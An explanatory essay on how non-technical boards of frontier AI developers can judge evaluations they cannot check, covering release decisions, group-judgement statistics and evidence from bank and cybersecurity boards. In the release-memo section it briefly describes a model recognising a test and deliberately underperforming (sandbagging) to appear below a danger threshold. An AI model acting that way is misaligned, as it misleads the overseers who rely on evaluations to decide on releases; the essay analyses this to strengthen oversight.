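# How non-technical boards oversee frontier AI risks they cannot evaluate directly

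## What a board must decide about frontier AI, and why it cannot check the answer itself

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little help. A handful of companies develop them. The board of such a company normally has final legal authority. Its perhaps five to fifteen members, called directors, appoint the chief executive, supervise the other executives and approve the largest decisions. Some of those decisions now involve risks to people outside the company. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers, or it might act in ways its developer never intended. The board may have to decide whether to release the model, delay it or stop the work. Yet most directors come from business, law, finance or public service, and non-technical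 directors cannot check the technical evidence about a model themselves.

### What boards do and what they leave to management

Management runs the company day to day, which includes hiring staff, training models and choosing which tests to run. The board, which traditionally meets once a quarter, sets strategy, budget and the amount of risk the company will bear, then asks whether management has kept to them. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of the electronics maker Logitech, said in McKinsey's panel discussion *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks* that the board's role "is not to manage AI". He wants directors to make sure the company moves fast enough to profit, with clear limits where it cannot accept failure. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect every board member to be highly technical.

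Some directors are executives of the company or large investors in it. An independent director has no job there and no other tie that could sway their judgement. Without independent directors, executives on the board would in effect be supervising themselves.

Boards also divide their work among committees, small groups of directors who can spend longer on one subject. The audit committee oversees the accounts and often risk, the compensation committee sets executives' pay, and the nominating committee looks for new directors. Ammanath's *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* cites a Deloitte survey in which 72% of boards had at least one committee responsible for risk. Technology committees are much rarer. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) reports that 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021. A frontier developer may also have a committee that oversees safety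 and security, as OpenAI does. Such a committee can read more than the full board can, but it has only the authority that the board or the company's founding documents give it.

### Three kinds of body

The developer's own board has the most direct control. It can refuse or postpone a release, halt a model's training, move money between teams, and dismiss the chief executive.

Some developers have a second body above the board, meant to protect a public mission from investor pressure. The best-known examples are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body influences the company mainly by appointing directors. Whether it can also intervene in a particular release depends on the company's founding documents. It is further removed from the laboratory than the board is, so it probably won't learn what the board fails to learn.

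The third kind is the board of a company that uses AI but does not develop it, such as a bank, an airline or a retail chain. Its directors cannot retrain the model or make the developer withdraw it. They can decide whether to buy it, which tasks to use it for, what data it can access, and when a person must approve what it does. In *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide for directors, Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen (2025) divide this work into strategy, the allocation of money, risk, and the board's own competence. They warn that a purchased model can give different answers to identical inputs, and that some faults appear only once thousands of people use it, long after the vendor's demonstration. Many boards have not yet taken the first steps. In a 2025 survey they cite, with 211 respondents, 21% said their board had audited where the company used AI, and about 11% said it had approved an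 annual AI budget.

The user's board therefore depends on the developer's board. If the developer misjudges a model, the error passes to every customer, and few of them can detect it.

### The decisions that come back to a developer's board

One decision a board must make is whether to approve a safety framework, the developer's published rules linking what a model can do to the safeguards it must have. The central parts of a framework are capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Directors who approve a framework decide how much danger to accept and who may change that limit later.

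For a release, management presents the results of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) and argues that the model is below a threshold, or that the safeguards are good enough for a model above it. Some boards may vote on each release, while others are only told about it and can object. Incidents leave less time: if a thief may have copied the model, or the model may have reached systems that its testers meant to keep closed to it, somebody has to decide within hours whether to switch it off and whom to tell.

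The fourth decision is how much to spend on safeguards. They need staff, computing power and time that could go to the next product instead. Spending on testing this year also limits what the board can know about next year's model, which a director who treats safety spending as just another cost may overlook.

### One release memo, line by line

In this invented example, a developer named Norvane asks its board on a Thursday to approve a release for the following Tuesday. Management's memo contains six claims.

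| Management writes | What a lay director can find out | What takes technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Our team tested the model from 2 to 11 March." | Who ran the tests, and whether they used the version now up for release | Whether any later change to the model matters |
| "The plan called for 21 days of testing. We judged ten sufficient." | Who moved the deadline, and whether they had already seen results | What eleven more days would have turned up |
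| "In 20 attempts the model never completed the weapons-planning task, so it is below the threshold." | Whether the log shows 20 failures, and whether this is the threshold the board approved | Whether failure at the task shows inability |
| "An outside firm reviewed our findings." | Who chose and paid the firm, and whether it ran tests or read a summary | Whether its methods were good enough |
| "Our filters stopped 99% of harmful requests." | How many requests there were, and who wrote them | Whether a determined attacker would find one that nobody tried |
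| "The remaining risk is acceptable." | Whether anyone at the company disagreed | How large the remaining risk is |

The middle column is more useful than a director might expect. A halved testing period, or a test on the wrong version of the model, is a serious finding. A director who knows nothing about machine learning can discover either by reading the documents for an afternoon. The last line of the memo isn't really a technical claim. Engineers can estimate the size of a risk, but the board must decide whether the company may impose it on other people.

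But the decision depends on the third row, which a lay director cannot interpret alone. The model may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or none of the tools a real attacker would have. It may have recognised that it was in a test and performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Or the task may be too unlike the real danger for the result to be informative. The memo would read the same in each case. The failures could also be due to chance, since a model that succeeds at one attempt in ten, each independent of the others, would still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

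One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures quite proves that it can't. This helps non-technical directors a little, because they can take an alarming result closer to face value than a reassuring one. When a result is reassuring, they can ask which other explanations for the model's failure the testers tried to rule out, and how, but they may be unable to tell whether the answer is sound or only well expressed.

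### Why the difficulty persists

A board depends on management, the people it is supposed to oversee, for nearly everything it knows. PwC's *Using AI in the boardroom* (2025) describes this as an agency problem, the economists' term for what goes wrong when one party must rely on another whose interests differ. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. The dependence is especially strong at a frontier developer, because the model, the test logs and most of the people who understand them are inside the company, and the executives asking for approval usually have money and reputation at stake in the launch. Oversight can fail even if nobody lies, because whoever condenses 600 pages of results into ten slides has already made a good part of the decision.

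Lay boards ordinarily rely on experts. *Board Oversight of AI*, by Gesser, Juergens and Regner, partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, notes that directors may rely on management and outside specialists, and that Delaware law protects them under certain conditions if they do. That may shield a director from liability, but it does not make the expert right, and when the expert is also the person seeking the board's approval, the board still depends on the person whose request it is judging. PwC suggests that directors use AI tools to get independent data and test what management tells them. Such a tool can compare the board's papers with public disclosures or find a contradiction in them, but it cannot find a failed test that management left out of everything the tool was given to read.

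The quality of safety testing is also hard to judge afterwards. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or no capable person may have tried to misuse it yet. A board that delays a release will never see what would have happened otherwise. Safety testing is much like what economists call a credence good, such as some car repairs, where the buyer cannot tell even afterwards whether the work was necessary or well done.

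The worst outcomes are also rare, so a board learns little from a clean record. In another invented case, a board thinks the chance of catastrophe per release is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Twenty releases then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of that was about 82% if the risk was 1%, and about 98% if it was 0.1%. The board should now put the odds on the lower risk at about 55 to 45, barely better than the even odds it started with. Most directors would feel much surer than that after twenty successes. Even this small gain in confidence is generous, because the calculation assumes all twenty models are equally dangerous, when each may well be more capable than the last.

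### Hospitals and banks

Lay boards govern other expert work by relying on indirect evidence. Few members of a hospital board could judge an operation, and few bank directors could rebuild the formula that prices a complicated loan. A hospital board compares the hospital's deaths and infections with those of similar hospitals, and relies on licensed doctors and outside inspectors. Bank directors have audited accounts, rules on how much capital the bank must hold, and government supervisors who see many banks at once. Much of this carries over to AI. A board can ask who did the checking, insist that outsiders be involved, and follow up on incidents.

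The board of a frontier AI developer has fewer comparable cases to judge by than the board of a hospital or bank. A hospital performs thousands of operations a year and a bank makes thousands of loans, so poor work shows up in the figures, though sometimes late. A frontier developer releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, and has few peers to compare itself with. Its testers also don't belong to a long-established profession that agrees on what a competent examination includes. Any harm may also fall mostly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

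The bank is still the closer of the two comparisons because the collapse of a whole bank is rare, even though bad loans are common. Bank directors therefore have as little experience of collapse to draw on as boards overseeing frontier AI have of its most serious risks. In 2008, some banks failed even though they had audited accounts and official supervisors.

### How much directors know

Recent surveys suggest that most boards have little AI expertise, though most of these surveys come from organisations that sell to boards. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed about 600 directors of US public companies for its *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, published in September. When asked to pick up to three skills that their board needed to strengthen, 71% chose AI. Recruitment may not close the gap soon, since 81% called fit with the board's culture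 very important in a new director and only 27% said the same of specialised expertise.

Directors also give the information they receive poor ratings. According to OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA*, a Spanish press report on the same survey, 46% rated the information on their company's AI strategy as good or excellent. For measures linking the results and risks of AI to business performance, 82% rated the information fair or poor, or said they received none. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, concludes that companies may waste their investments. That is the usual concern in this literature, and it is separate from whether a model is dangerous.

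Deloitte's *Governance of AI* survey drew 695 responses in January and February 2025. Two-thirds said that their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition. *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and board members by the management consultancy BCG, found that 75% of board members thought their knowledge of AI was equal to or ahead of their peers'. The two results are compatible, because a director can know as much as other directors and still know very little. Nearly 40% of the chief executives in BCG's survey said that boards lacked an informed view of how AI was changing their companies' prospects for growth.

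In Deloitte's survey, 17% of respondents said AI was on the agenda of every board meeting, and 31% said it was not on the agenda at all. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports a newer figure, from a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. The samples differ, so the rise from 17% to 26% is weak evidence of a trend. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a US membership body that publishes guidance for directors, more than 62% of respondents said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, a less demanding measure than discussing it at every meeting.

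In a survey by the consultancy Protiviti, AI is on every board agenda at 63% of the organisations that report high returns from it and at 13% of those that report low returns. Protiviti overstates this result when it presents regular oversight as something that sets the more successful organisations apart. A company that is making money from AI has more to discuss, and the same respondents reported both the returns and how often AI was on the agenda.

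These surveys cover companies in general, most of which use AI rather than build it, and their questions are mainly about skills, strategy and returns. Directors of a frontier developer may well know more about the technology than the average respondent, but none of the figures measures whether they could tell a sound evaluation from a weak one.

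## Deciding when to trust a group's judgement over one expert's

When directors cannot judge a model's evaluations individually, whether they should rely on their joint judgement depends on whose judgement they would otherwise use. A group usually does better than its average member, and averaging the members' estimates guarantees that it does no worse. It does better than its best member much less often, mostly on problems where someone who finds the answer can prove it to the rest. Whether it does better than an outside expert depends on how much better the expert is and on how many mistakes the group's members share.

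A board that has heard that crowds are wise could outvote the only person in the room who understands the test results. But the evidence it has in mind shows only that groups judge better than their average member, not that they judge better than an expert.

A group can pool its members' separate judgements, which means combining them by a rule such as averaging or voting, without discussion. Or it can deliberate, which means members exchange reasons before they judge. Most of the mathematics of group judgement describes pooling, but boards mostly deliberate and then sometimes vote.

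### What a majority vote adds

The oldest result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) explains the theorem and later attempts to repair it. The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

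If seven directors vote on whether a model is below a capability threshold, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 71% of the time. This is the chance that at least four of them are right. The chance that four particular directors are right and the other three wrong is 0.6⁴ × 0.4³, or about 0.83%. There are 35 ways to pick the four, so the chance that exactly four are right is 29.0%. The same calculation gives 26.1% for exactly five, 13.1% for six and 2.8% for all seven, and the four figures add up to 71%.

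If seven directors vote independently and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time, so the vote does worse than any single director.

A majority vote of the seven directors is right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for each director alone, which is a useful but modest gain. An expert who is right 80% of the time is still more accurate than the group. Matching that expert would take 17 such directors, which is more than most boards have.

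Directors may also be right more than half the time on some kinds of cases and less than half the time on others. In a hypothetical example, nine in ten models are harmless. Each director approves 95% of the harmless models but objects to only 30% of the dangerous ones, and is therefore right about 89% of the time. If seven such directors vote independently by simple majority, the board is right about 91% of the time. But it stops only 13% of the dangerous models, while a single director would stop 30%. Voting makes the board better at approving harmless models, which it already did well, but worse at stopping dangerous ones, which is its most important task.

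Some later versions of the theorem deal with this by asking more of the voters. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a court: each judge must be more likely right than wrong when the defendant is guilty, and also when the defendant is innocent. A board's general record of good decisions says little about whether its members meet the equivalent test for dangerous models. (A voting rule that lets a minority block a release would change the figures.)

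### What averaging guarantees

Some of a board's questions have numerical answers. In another invented case, four directors estimate the chance that an outsider will get past a model's safeguards within a year. Their estimates are 2%, 5%, 8% and 25%, and the true chance is 15%.

Their average is 10%, which misses by five points. Statisticians usually square errors, so that large misses count for more, and the squared error of the average is 25. The directors' own squared errors are 169, 100, 49 and 100, or 104.5 on average. The difference comes from their disagreement. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean, is (64 + 25 + 4 + 225) ÷ 4 = 79.5, and 104.5 − 79.5 = 25. This holds for any set of estimates:

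squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The squared error of a group's average estimate can't be larger than the average squared error of its members. Each director's error is the difference between their estimate and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging it over the group gives the variance of the estimates, the squared error of the group's average, and a term that multiplies the two differences. That last term is zero because differences from an average cancel out. The directors' average squared error is therefore the squared error of the group's average plus the variance, which is never negative.

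If the chair dropped the director's 25% estimate as an obvious outlier, as many sensible chairs would, the group's average would fall to 5% and its error would double from five percentage points to ten.

The average also beat the best director, whose 8% missed by seven points, but that was luck. Had the true chance been 5%, the average would still have missed by five points, while one director would have been exactly right and two others within three points. The identity would have contained the same figures, 104.5, 79.5 and 25. It therefore guarantees that the average will do at least as well as the average member, but not that it will match the best one.

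It doesn't show that a board should seek disagreement for its own sake either, since a wild guess raises the average error as well as the variance. The Hong-Page theorem, a separate and disputed result about diverse groups of problem-solvers, is more relevant to deciding whom to appoint.

### Seven directors and one slide deck

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to defend in a boardroom. A secret ballot stops directors from copying each other, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is not enough. People who have seen the same evidence, or learned the same concepts, tend to be right or wrong together even if they never speak. Because their errors are correlated, adding judges does not cancel them.

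Simple algebra shows how much this costs. Suppose that *n* directors make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two of them correlate at *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the error of one director has variance *v*, the error of their average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent directors has error variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent directors that the group is worth:

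*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Seven directors whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.75 independent judges, or 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.5). An eighth director would raise this to 1.78, and even a thousand could not raise it above 2.

The 0.5 is illustrative, but a board could easily reach it. If all seven directors prepare from the same management slides, and the slides leave out a failed test, none of them knows about it. Their seven approvals then look like strong support but amount to fewer than two independent opinions.

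Giving the board a second source of information helps far more than adding an eighth director. Suppose four directors get their briefing from management and three from an outside reviewer whose errors are independent of management's. If errors still correlate at 0.5 within each group, the seven together are now about as reliable as three independent directors.

Voting can worsen the effect of a misleading briefing. Suppose the slides are accurate four times in five, and each director is right 70% of the time when they are accurate and 20% when they mislead, which gives the same 60% overall as before. When the slides mislead, a majority of seven directors is right only about 3% of the time, compared with 20% for a single director. As more directors are added, the board becomes almost certain to be right when the slides are accurate and wrong when they mislead, so its overall reliability never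 passes 80%. Dietrich and Spiekermann likewise conclude that larger groups can be more reliable than smaller ones, but that the claim that very large groups become infallible is untenable.

The more the directors' errors correlate, the less accurate an outside expert has to be to outperform the board's average judgement. To beat the average of seven independent directors, an expert's typical error must be at least 62% smaller than a single director's. If the directors' errors correlate at 0.5, 24% smaller is enough. Both figures assume that neither side errs consistently in one direction, which an expert who wants the release to go ahead may well do. A specialist who has spent a month with the test logs could plausibly meet the 24% threshold, so a board whose directors all relied on the same briefing has a weak case for overruling that specialist on a technical question.

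### The search for a generally intelligent group

If some boards were good at judging almost everything, past success would be a reason to trust them on AI. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) investigated whether such groups exist. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single score for general intelligence. The researchers looked for an equivalent score for groups.

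Researchers tested 699 people in two studies. In one, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks, then an architectural design problem. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, a score that captures what the results have in common, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups in one study and 44% in the other. In the checkers study, groups' scores on this factor correlated at 0.52 with how well they played.

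Across both studies, the group score correlated only weakly with members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and in groups with more women (0.23). Women's better scores on the eyes test seemed largely to explain why groups with more women did better. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

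This research compares groups with other groups, not with their own best members or outside experts, so a group could rank first among the 152 groups and still do worse than one good architect.

How informative a group's score is also depends on the task. In the checkers study, the score correlated at 0.86 with performance on the visual puzzles and 0.80 with a shared typing exercise, but at only 0.42 with the moral judgements and 0.38 with brainstorming. Approving a risky release is more like making a moral judgement than typing, so even in the study's own data, the score is least informative about the tasks closest to a board's work.

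Other researchers doubted that the factor exists. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples and found that it explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants had made little effort, which would make scores on unrelated tasks rise and fall together. In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that these critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support their suspicion about effort, but agreed that the measures needed improvement.

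In *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis describe giving four tasks to 324 people in 86 groups that communicated only by text chat. The average correlation between a group's results on any two tasks was −0.05, and no common factor appeared. A common factor did appear when 91 people did the same tasks alone. Barlow and Dennis concluded that the original studies had measured how well people work together face to face. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, an earlier study of online groups, had found that the ability to infer what other people are thinking and feeling predicted collective intelligence equally well online and face to face.

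Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta offered a simpler explanation, that clever groups are made up of clever people. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that in Bates and Gupta's studies, members' average IQ "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences". That is very hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.15, though differences in the tasks may explain part of the discrepancy.

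Two reviews in 2021 disagreed about whether groups have a general factor of collective intelligence. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for one. How members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill or the make-up of the group. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that the review, which Woolley co-wrote, pooled only its authors' own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out published studies with contrary findings.

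Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed a wider set of studies in *g versus c*. The group factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on a later task, in eight samples with 857 groups. Members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06, in five samples with 366 groups. This seems to favour Woolley, but three older meta-analyses had put the IQ figure at about 0.28, and around 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. The most telling finding is that every attempt by Woolley and her associates to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed in whole or in part.

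Newer work partly supports the critics but has not settled the dispute. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed data from 22 studies and now favour a model in which collective memory, attention and reasoning are separate parts of a general ability. *A Recipe for Dyadic Collective Intelligence for Well-Structured Tasks*, a study of 105 pairs of students, found that the members' intelligence and confidence predicted a pair's results best. It confirmed the role of social sensitivity but not of equal speaking time or the share of women.

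A board shouldn't rely much on a factor that independent teams have such trouble finding. Even a correlation of 0.26 would account for only about 7% of the differences in group performance. Rowe, Hattie and Munro also describe another review, which found a single factor only on well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles and several separate factors on planning and decision-making tasks. So directors who handled a merger well have learned little about how well they will judge a model.

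### When groups match or beat their best member

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades giving groups problems with provable answers. In one, each of ten letters secretly stands for a different digit. In each round, solvers propose a sum in letters, see the result in letters, guess what a letter stands for and learn whether they are right. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues found in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006) that groups of three, four or five needed fewer rounds than the best of an equal number of people working alone. Groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

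A logic puzzle called the Wason selection task shows how this can happen. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards that could disprove the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

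In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to students alone and in groups of five or six. About one in ten students solved it alone, but most of the groups solved it. At that rate, a group of six has a 47% chance of including someone who could solve it alone. More groups succeeded than that would explain, so some must have worked out in discussion what none of their members would have found alone.

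Laughlin explained this by demonstrability, meaning that a member who has the right answer can prove it to the rest. *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (Laughlin and Ellis, 1986) lists four conditions for this. The members must accept the same system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who has it must have the ability, time and will to explain it. On mathematical problems, one correct member is often enough for the group to reach the right answer. Where proof is harder, as with questions of general knowledge, the correct member usually needs at least one ally.

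Forecasts are harder still, because nobody can prove them correct when they are made. The best evidence on forecasting in teams comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The volunteers estimated the probability of political and economic events, such as a government falling by a given date, and the organisers scored the estimates once the outcomes were known. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters randomly assigned to share information and argue in online teams were more accurate than those assigned to work alone. Training in probability also improved accuracy, as did putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams.

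The project randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone, so that comparison does not prove that groups beat their best members, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The elite teams were very accurate, but their members had already proved to be exceptional forecasters. A board can rarely select its members that way, because it has no record of their scored forecasts.

The tournament's questions also closed within weeks or months, so forecasters soon learned how well they had done. Boards mostly lack this feedback. A board could get a little of it by asking directors to estimate, before a release, how likely outside researchers are to break the safeguards within 90 days. It cannot do the same for catastrophes, because they are too rare for the estimates to be scored.

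### Which questions about frontier AI have a provable answer

None of these experiments compared a group of laypeople with a specialist in a subject the group could not follow. Demonstrability is still a useful guide to that case, because it depends on the group's members as well as the question. When one of five machine-learning engineers points out a statistical flaw in an evaluation, it may be obvious to the other four, but the same engineer may be unable to prove it to seven lawyers and investors.

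| Question | Who could recognise a proof | How to use a group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run every test that its safety framework requires? | Any director who has the framework and the test log | Discuss it openly, since one director with the documents can settle it |
| Did the model really complete a dangerous task, or did the scoring go wrong? | Specialists who can inspect the record and repeat the test | Ask several specialists to examine it together and explain any disagreement |
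| Did the model hide its ability during testing? | Sometimes specialists, often nobody | Collect separate estimates from people who have used different methods |
| Will outsiders break the safeguards within 90 days? | Nobody until the 90 days are over | Average separate estimates and keep the scores |
| Is the remaining risk worth imposing on the public? | Nobody, because facts alone do not settle it | The board decides and gives its reasons |

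The question about the dangerous task is the one boards are most likely to get wrong. Directors' votes add almost nothing to the answer, but the question feels like one a board should be able to settle by discussion because it has a factual answer that competent people can find. The board does better to give the question to a group whose members can check one another's work, and to spend its own time finding out whether that group saw all the evidence and was free to disagree with management.

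A board with a single technical director has a similar problem. That director may spot a flaw but fail to persuade the other directors. This is less likely if a second person can follow the reasoning and confirm it.

Condorcet's theorem does not help a board decide whether the risk is worth taking, because it applies only where one answer is correct by some standard outside the vote. Philosophers disagree about whether value judgements have such answers, and even if they do, nobody can check how often directors get them right. A unanimous vote on this question is therefore not evidence that the board is right.

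## Choosing directors: expertise, independence and diversity

A frontier developer's board probably needs at least two directors who can interpret an evaluation themselves, and a majority from other fields. If the board has only one expert, the other directors can easily defer to that person and will find it hard to check their judgment. Studies of banks suggest, however, that boards made up mostly of experts can take on too much risk. Nobody has tested either effect on AI developers, so the evidence comes from banks and from boards that oversee cybersecurity. The experts' ties to the company also matter, because a director who understands the test results but needs its goodwill may keep quiet about them.

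### An expert director, a trained board or hired advisers

A board that lacks technical knowledge can appoint a director who has it, train the directors it already has, or pay outsiders for advice.

An expert director has a vote, reads the confidential papers and is in the room when a technical question comes up unexpectedly. Gesser and colleagues object that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the experience that a public company wants in a director, and those who do often have investments in AI companies or business with their suppliers. They add that few companies depend on AI enough to justify reserving a board seat for an expert in it, which is a good argument for an airline but not for a company whose main product is frontier AI. They also warn that other directors may defer to a designated expert instead of arguing, and may eventually stop learning about AI because they rely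 on the expert to understand it.

Training all directors avoids that problem and is cheap, but few boards do it systematically. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites an NACD report in which 17% of boards had a plan for educating directors about AI. A short course also teaches vocabulary more than judgement. A director who has taken one may know to ask whether the testers gave a model the right tools, but not be able to judge the answer. And directors who learn about AI risk from management will tend to see it as management does.

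Advisers can be specialists in whatever the board needs at the time, such as virology or network security, a range of expertise no single director could match. But they have no vote, and they answer the questions the board puts to them. Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts applies only if the company selected those experts with reasonable care, and choosing a good expert in an unfamiliar field takes some knowledge of that field.

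Training and an occasional adviser are probably enough for the board of a company that only uses AI. A frontier developer's board faces hard technical questions several times a year, and much of the risk falls on people outside the company, so I doubt that advice on request is enough. That board also needs someone who notices when it should ask for advice.

Boards may also appoint an AI expert without making effective use of that expertise. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance From Director Expertise to Board Effectiveness* tracked 1,120 companies from the end of 2021 to mid-2025. The share of boards reporting an AI expert rose from 15% to 25%, but by MSCI's measure only 14% had effectively integrated that expertise into their work.

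### Boards that oversee cybersecurity without experts

In cybersecurity, as in AI safety, directors must judge hidden weaknesses from reports by the people responsible for those weaknesses. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, some with cybersecurity expertise and some without, and 18 executives and consultants who support boards on the subject. They concluded that oversight by non-experts was mostly symbolic, even when those directors worked hard and did the same things as expert directors.

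Non-experts received the briefings but tended to ask questions like "How are we doing?", or whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some took their questions from published lists without fully understanding them. One consultant said that real understanding shows in the second, third, fourth and fifth questions. A former member of Nasdaq's board said of most boards that "all they can do is assess the credibility of the executives" who appear before them. Some boards relied on the company's security chief to teach them how to oversee security, an example of the circular governance that Sandlin and colleagues warn about in AI.

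Credibility is a poor guide if executives filter what they report. *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the same researchers' summary of their work, describes a question put to another 33 security chiefs: what share of their peers filter what the board sees to flatter themselves or their bosses? Half put it at 40% or more, and only one said that nobody did it. These were guesses about colleagues, so the figure is not a measured rate. Non-expert directors, however, generally did not see filtering as an obstacle. Some thought security chiefs had little reason to hide the truth, and others were confident that they would notice any filtering.

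Boards without experts also seem to think they don't need them, so the boards that most need an expert may be the least likely to look for one. Fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience. Yet in NACD's 2025 survey, 75% of about 160 respondents agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and only 27% agreed that the board would benefit from recruiting an expert.

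Security specialists have an interest in telling interviewers that boards need more security specialists. The researchers also judged oversight from people's descriptions of it and did not measure whether expert boards suffered fewer breaches. Lowry and colleagues say their analysis does not cover what level of expertise is best for a board.

### What happened at banks with expert boards

John Almandoz and András Tilcsik studied 1,307 US community banks between 1996 and 2012 in *When Experts Become Liabilities* (2016). They counted directors as domain experts if their main professional experience was in banking. Across the whole sample, the share of bankers on a board had no clear relation to the bank's survival. But among banks that were growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing intense local competition, those with a higher share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail.

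The researchers also interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts* reports that the interviews suggested three causes. Long experience made bankers slow to revise their view of a market. They were also overconfident, and one boasted that every deal was doable if you knew how to structure it. Lastly, the other directors stopped challenging them. Experts could also feel pressure to hide gaps in their knowledge, because everyone expected them to know. Because the interviews helped to produce the hypothesis, they offer a plausible explanation of the pattern but don't prove it.

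The researchers advise balancing bankers with people from other professions, not doing without experts. Most of the boards they studied had at least two bankers among about ten directors, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. A frontier developer fits their three conditions for uncertainty fairly well, since it grows fast, sells something new and has aggressive competitors.

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, examined US banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had simply picked compliant experts. A 2010 draft of the study covered between 193 and 322 financial institutions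 a year, each with more than $1 billion in assets. About a quarter of them had no financial expert among their independent directors, even though the draft defined experts broadly enough to include a finance professor or another company's accountant.

Minton and colleagues suggest that familiarity with complicated products may have made experts more willing to let the bank use them. Another possible explanation is that the experts were serving shareholders, who keep the profits from a risky bet while others bear part of the losses. This second explanation applies readily to AI, because a catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders. A director who understands the technology and answers only to shareholders might use that understanding to argue for more risk. A board therefore has to consider what duty its expert will have, as well as what the expert knows.

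German evidence points the other way. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum scored the supervisory boards of 29 large German banks on 14 biographical facts about each member's education, financial experience and management experience. Banks with higher-scoring boards lost less in the crisis, and the boards of many public-sector banks did not understand the products their banks held. A later review, *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024), lists studies from many countries and concludes that competent boards are associated with better performance. However, it leaves out both American studies described above, and many of the studies it lists measure profit.

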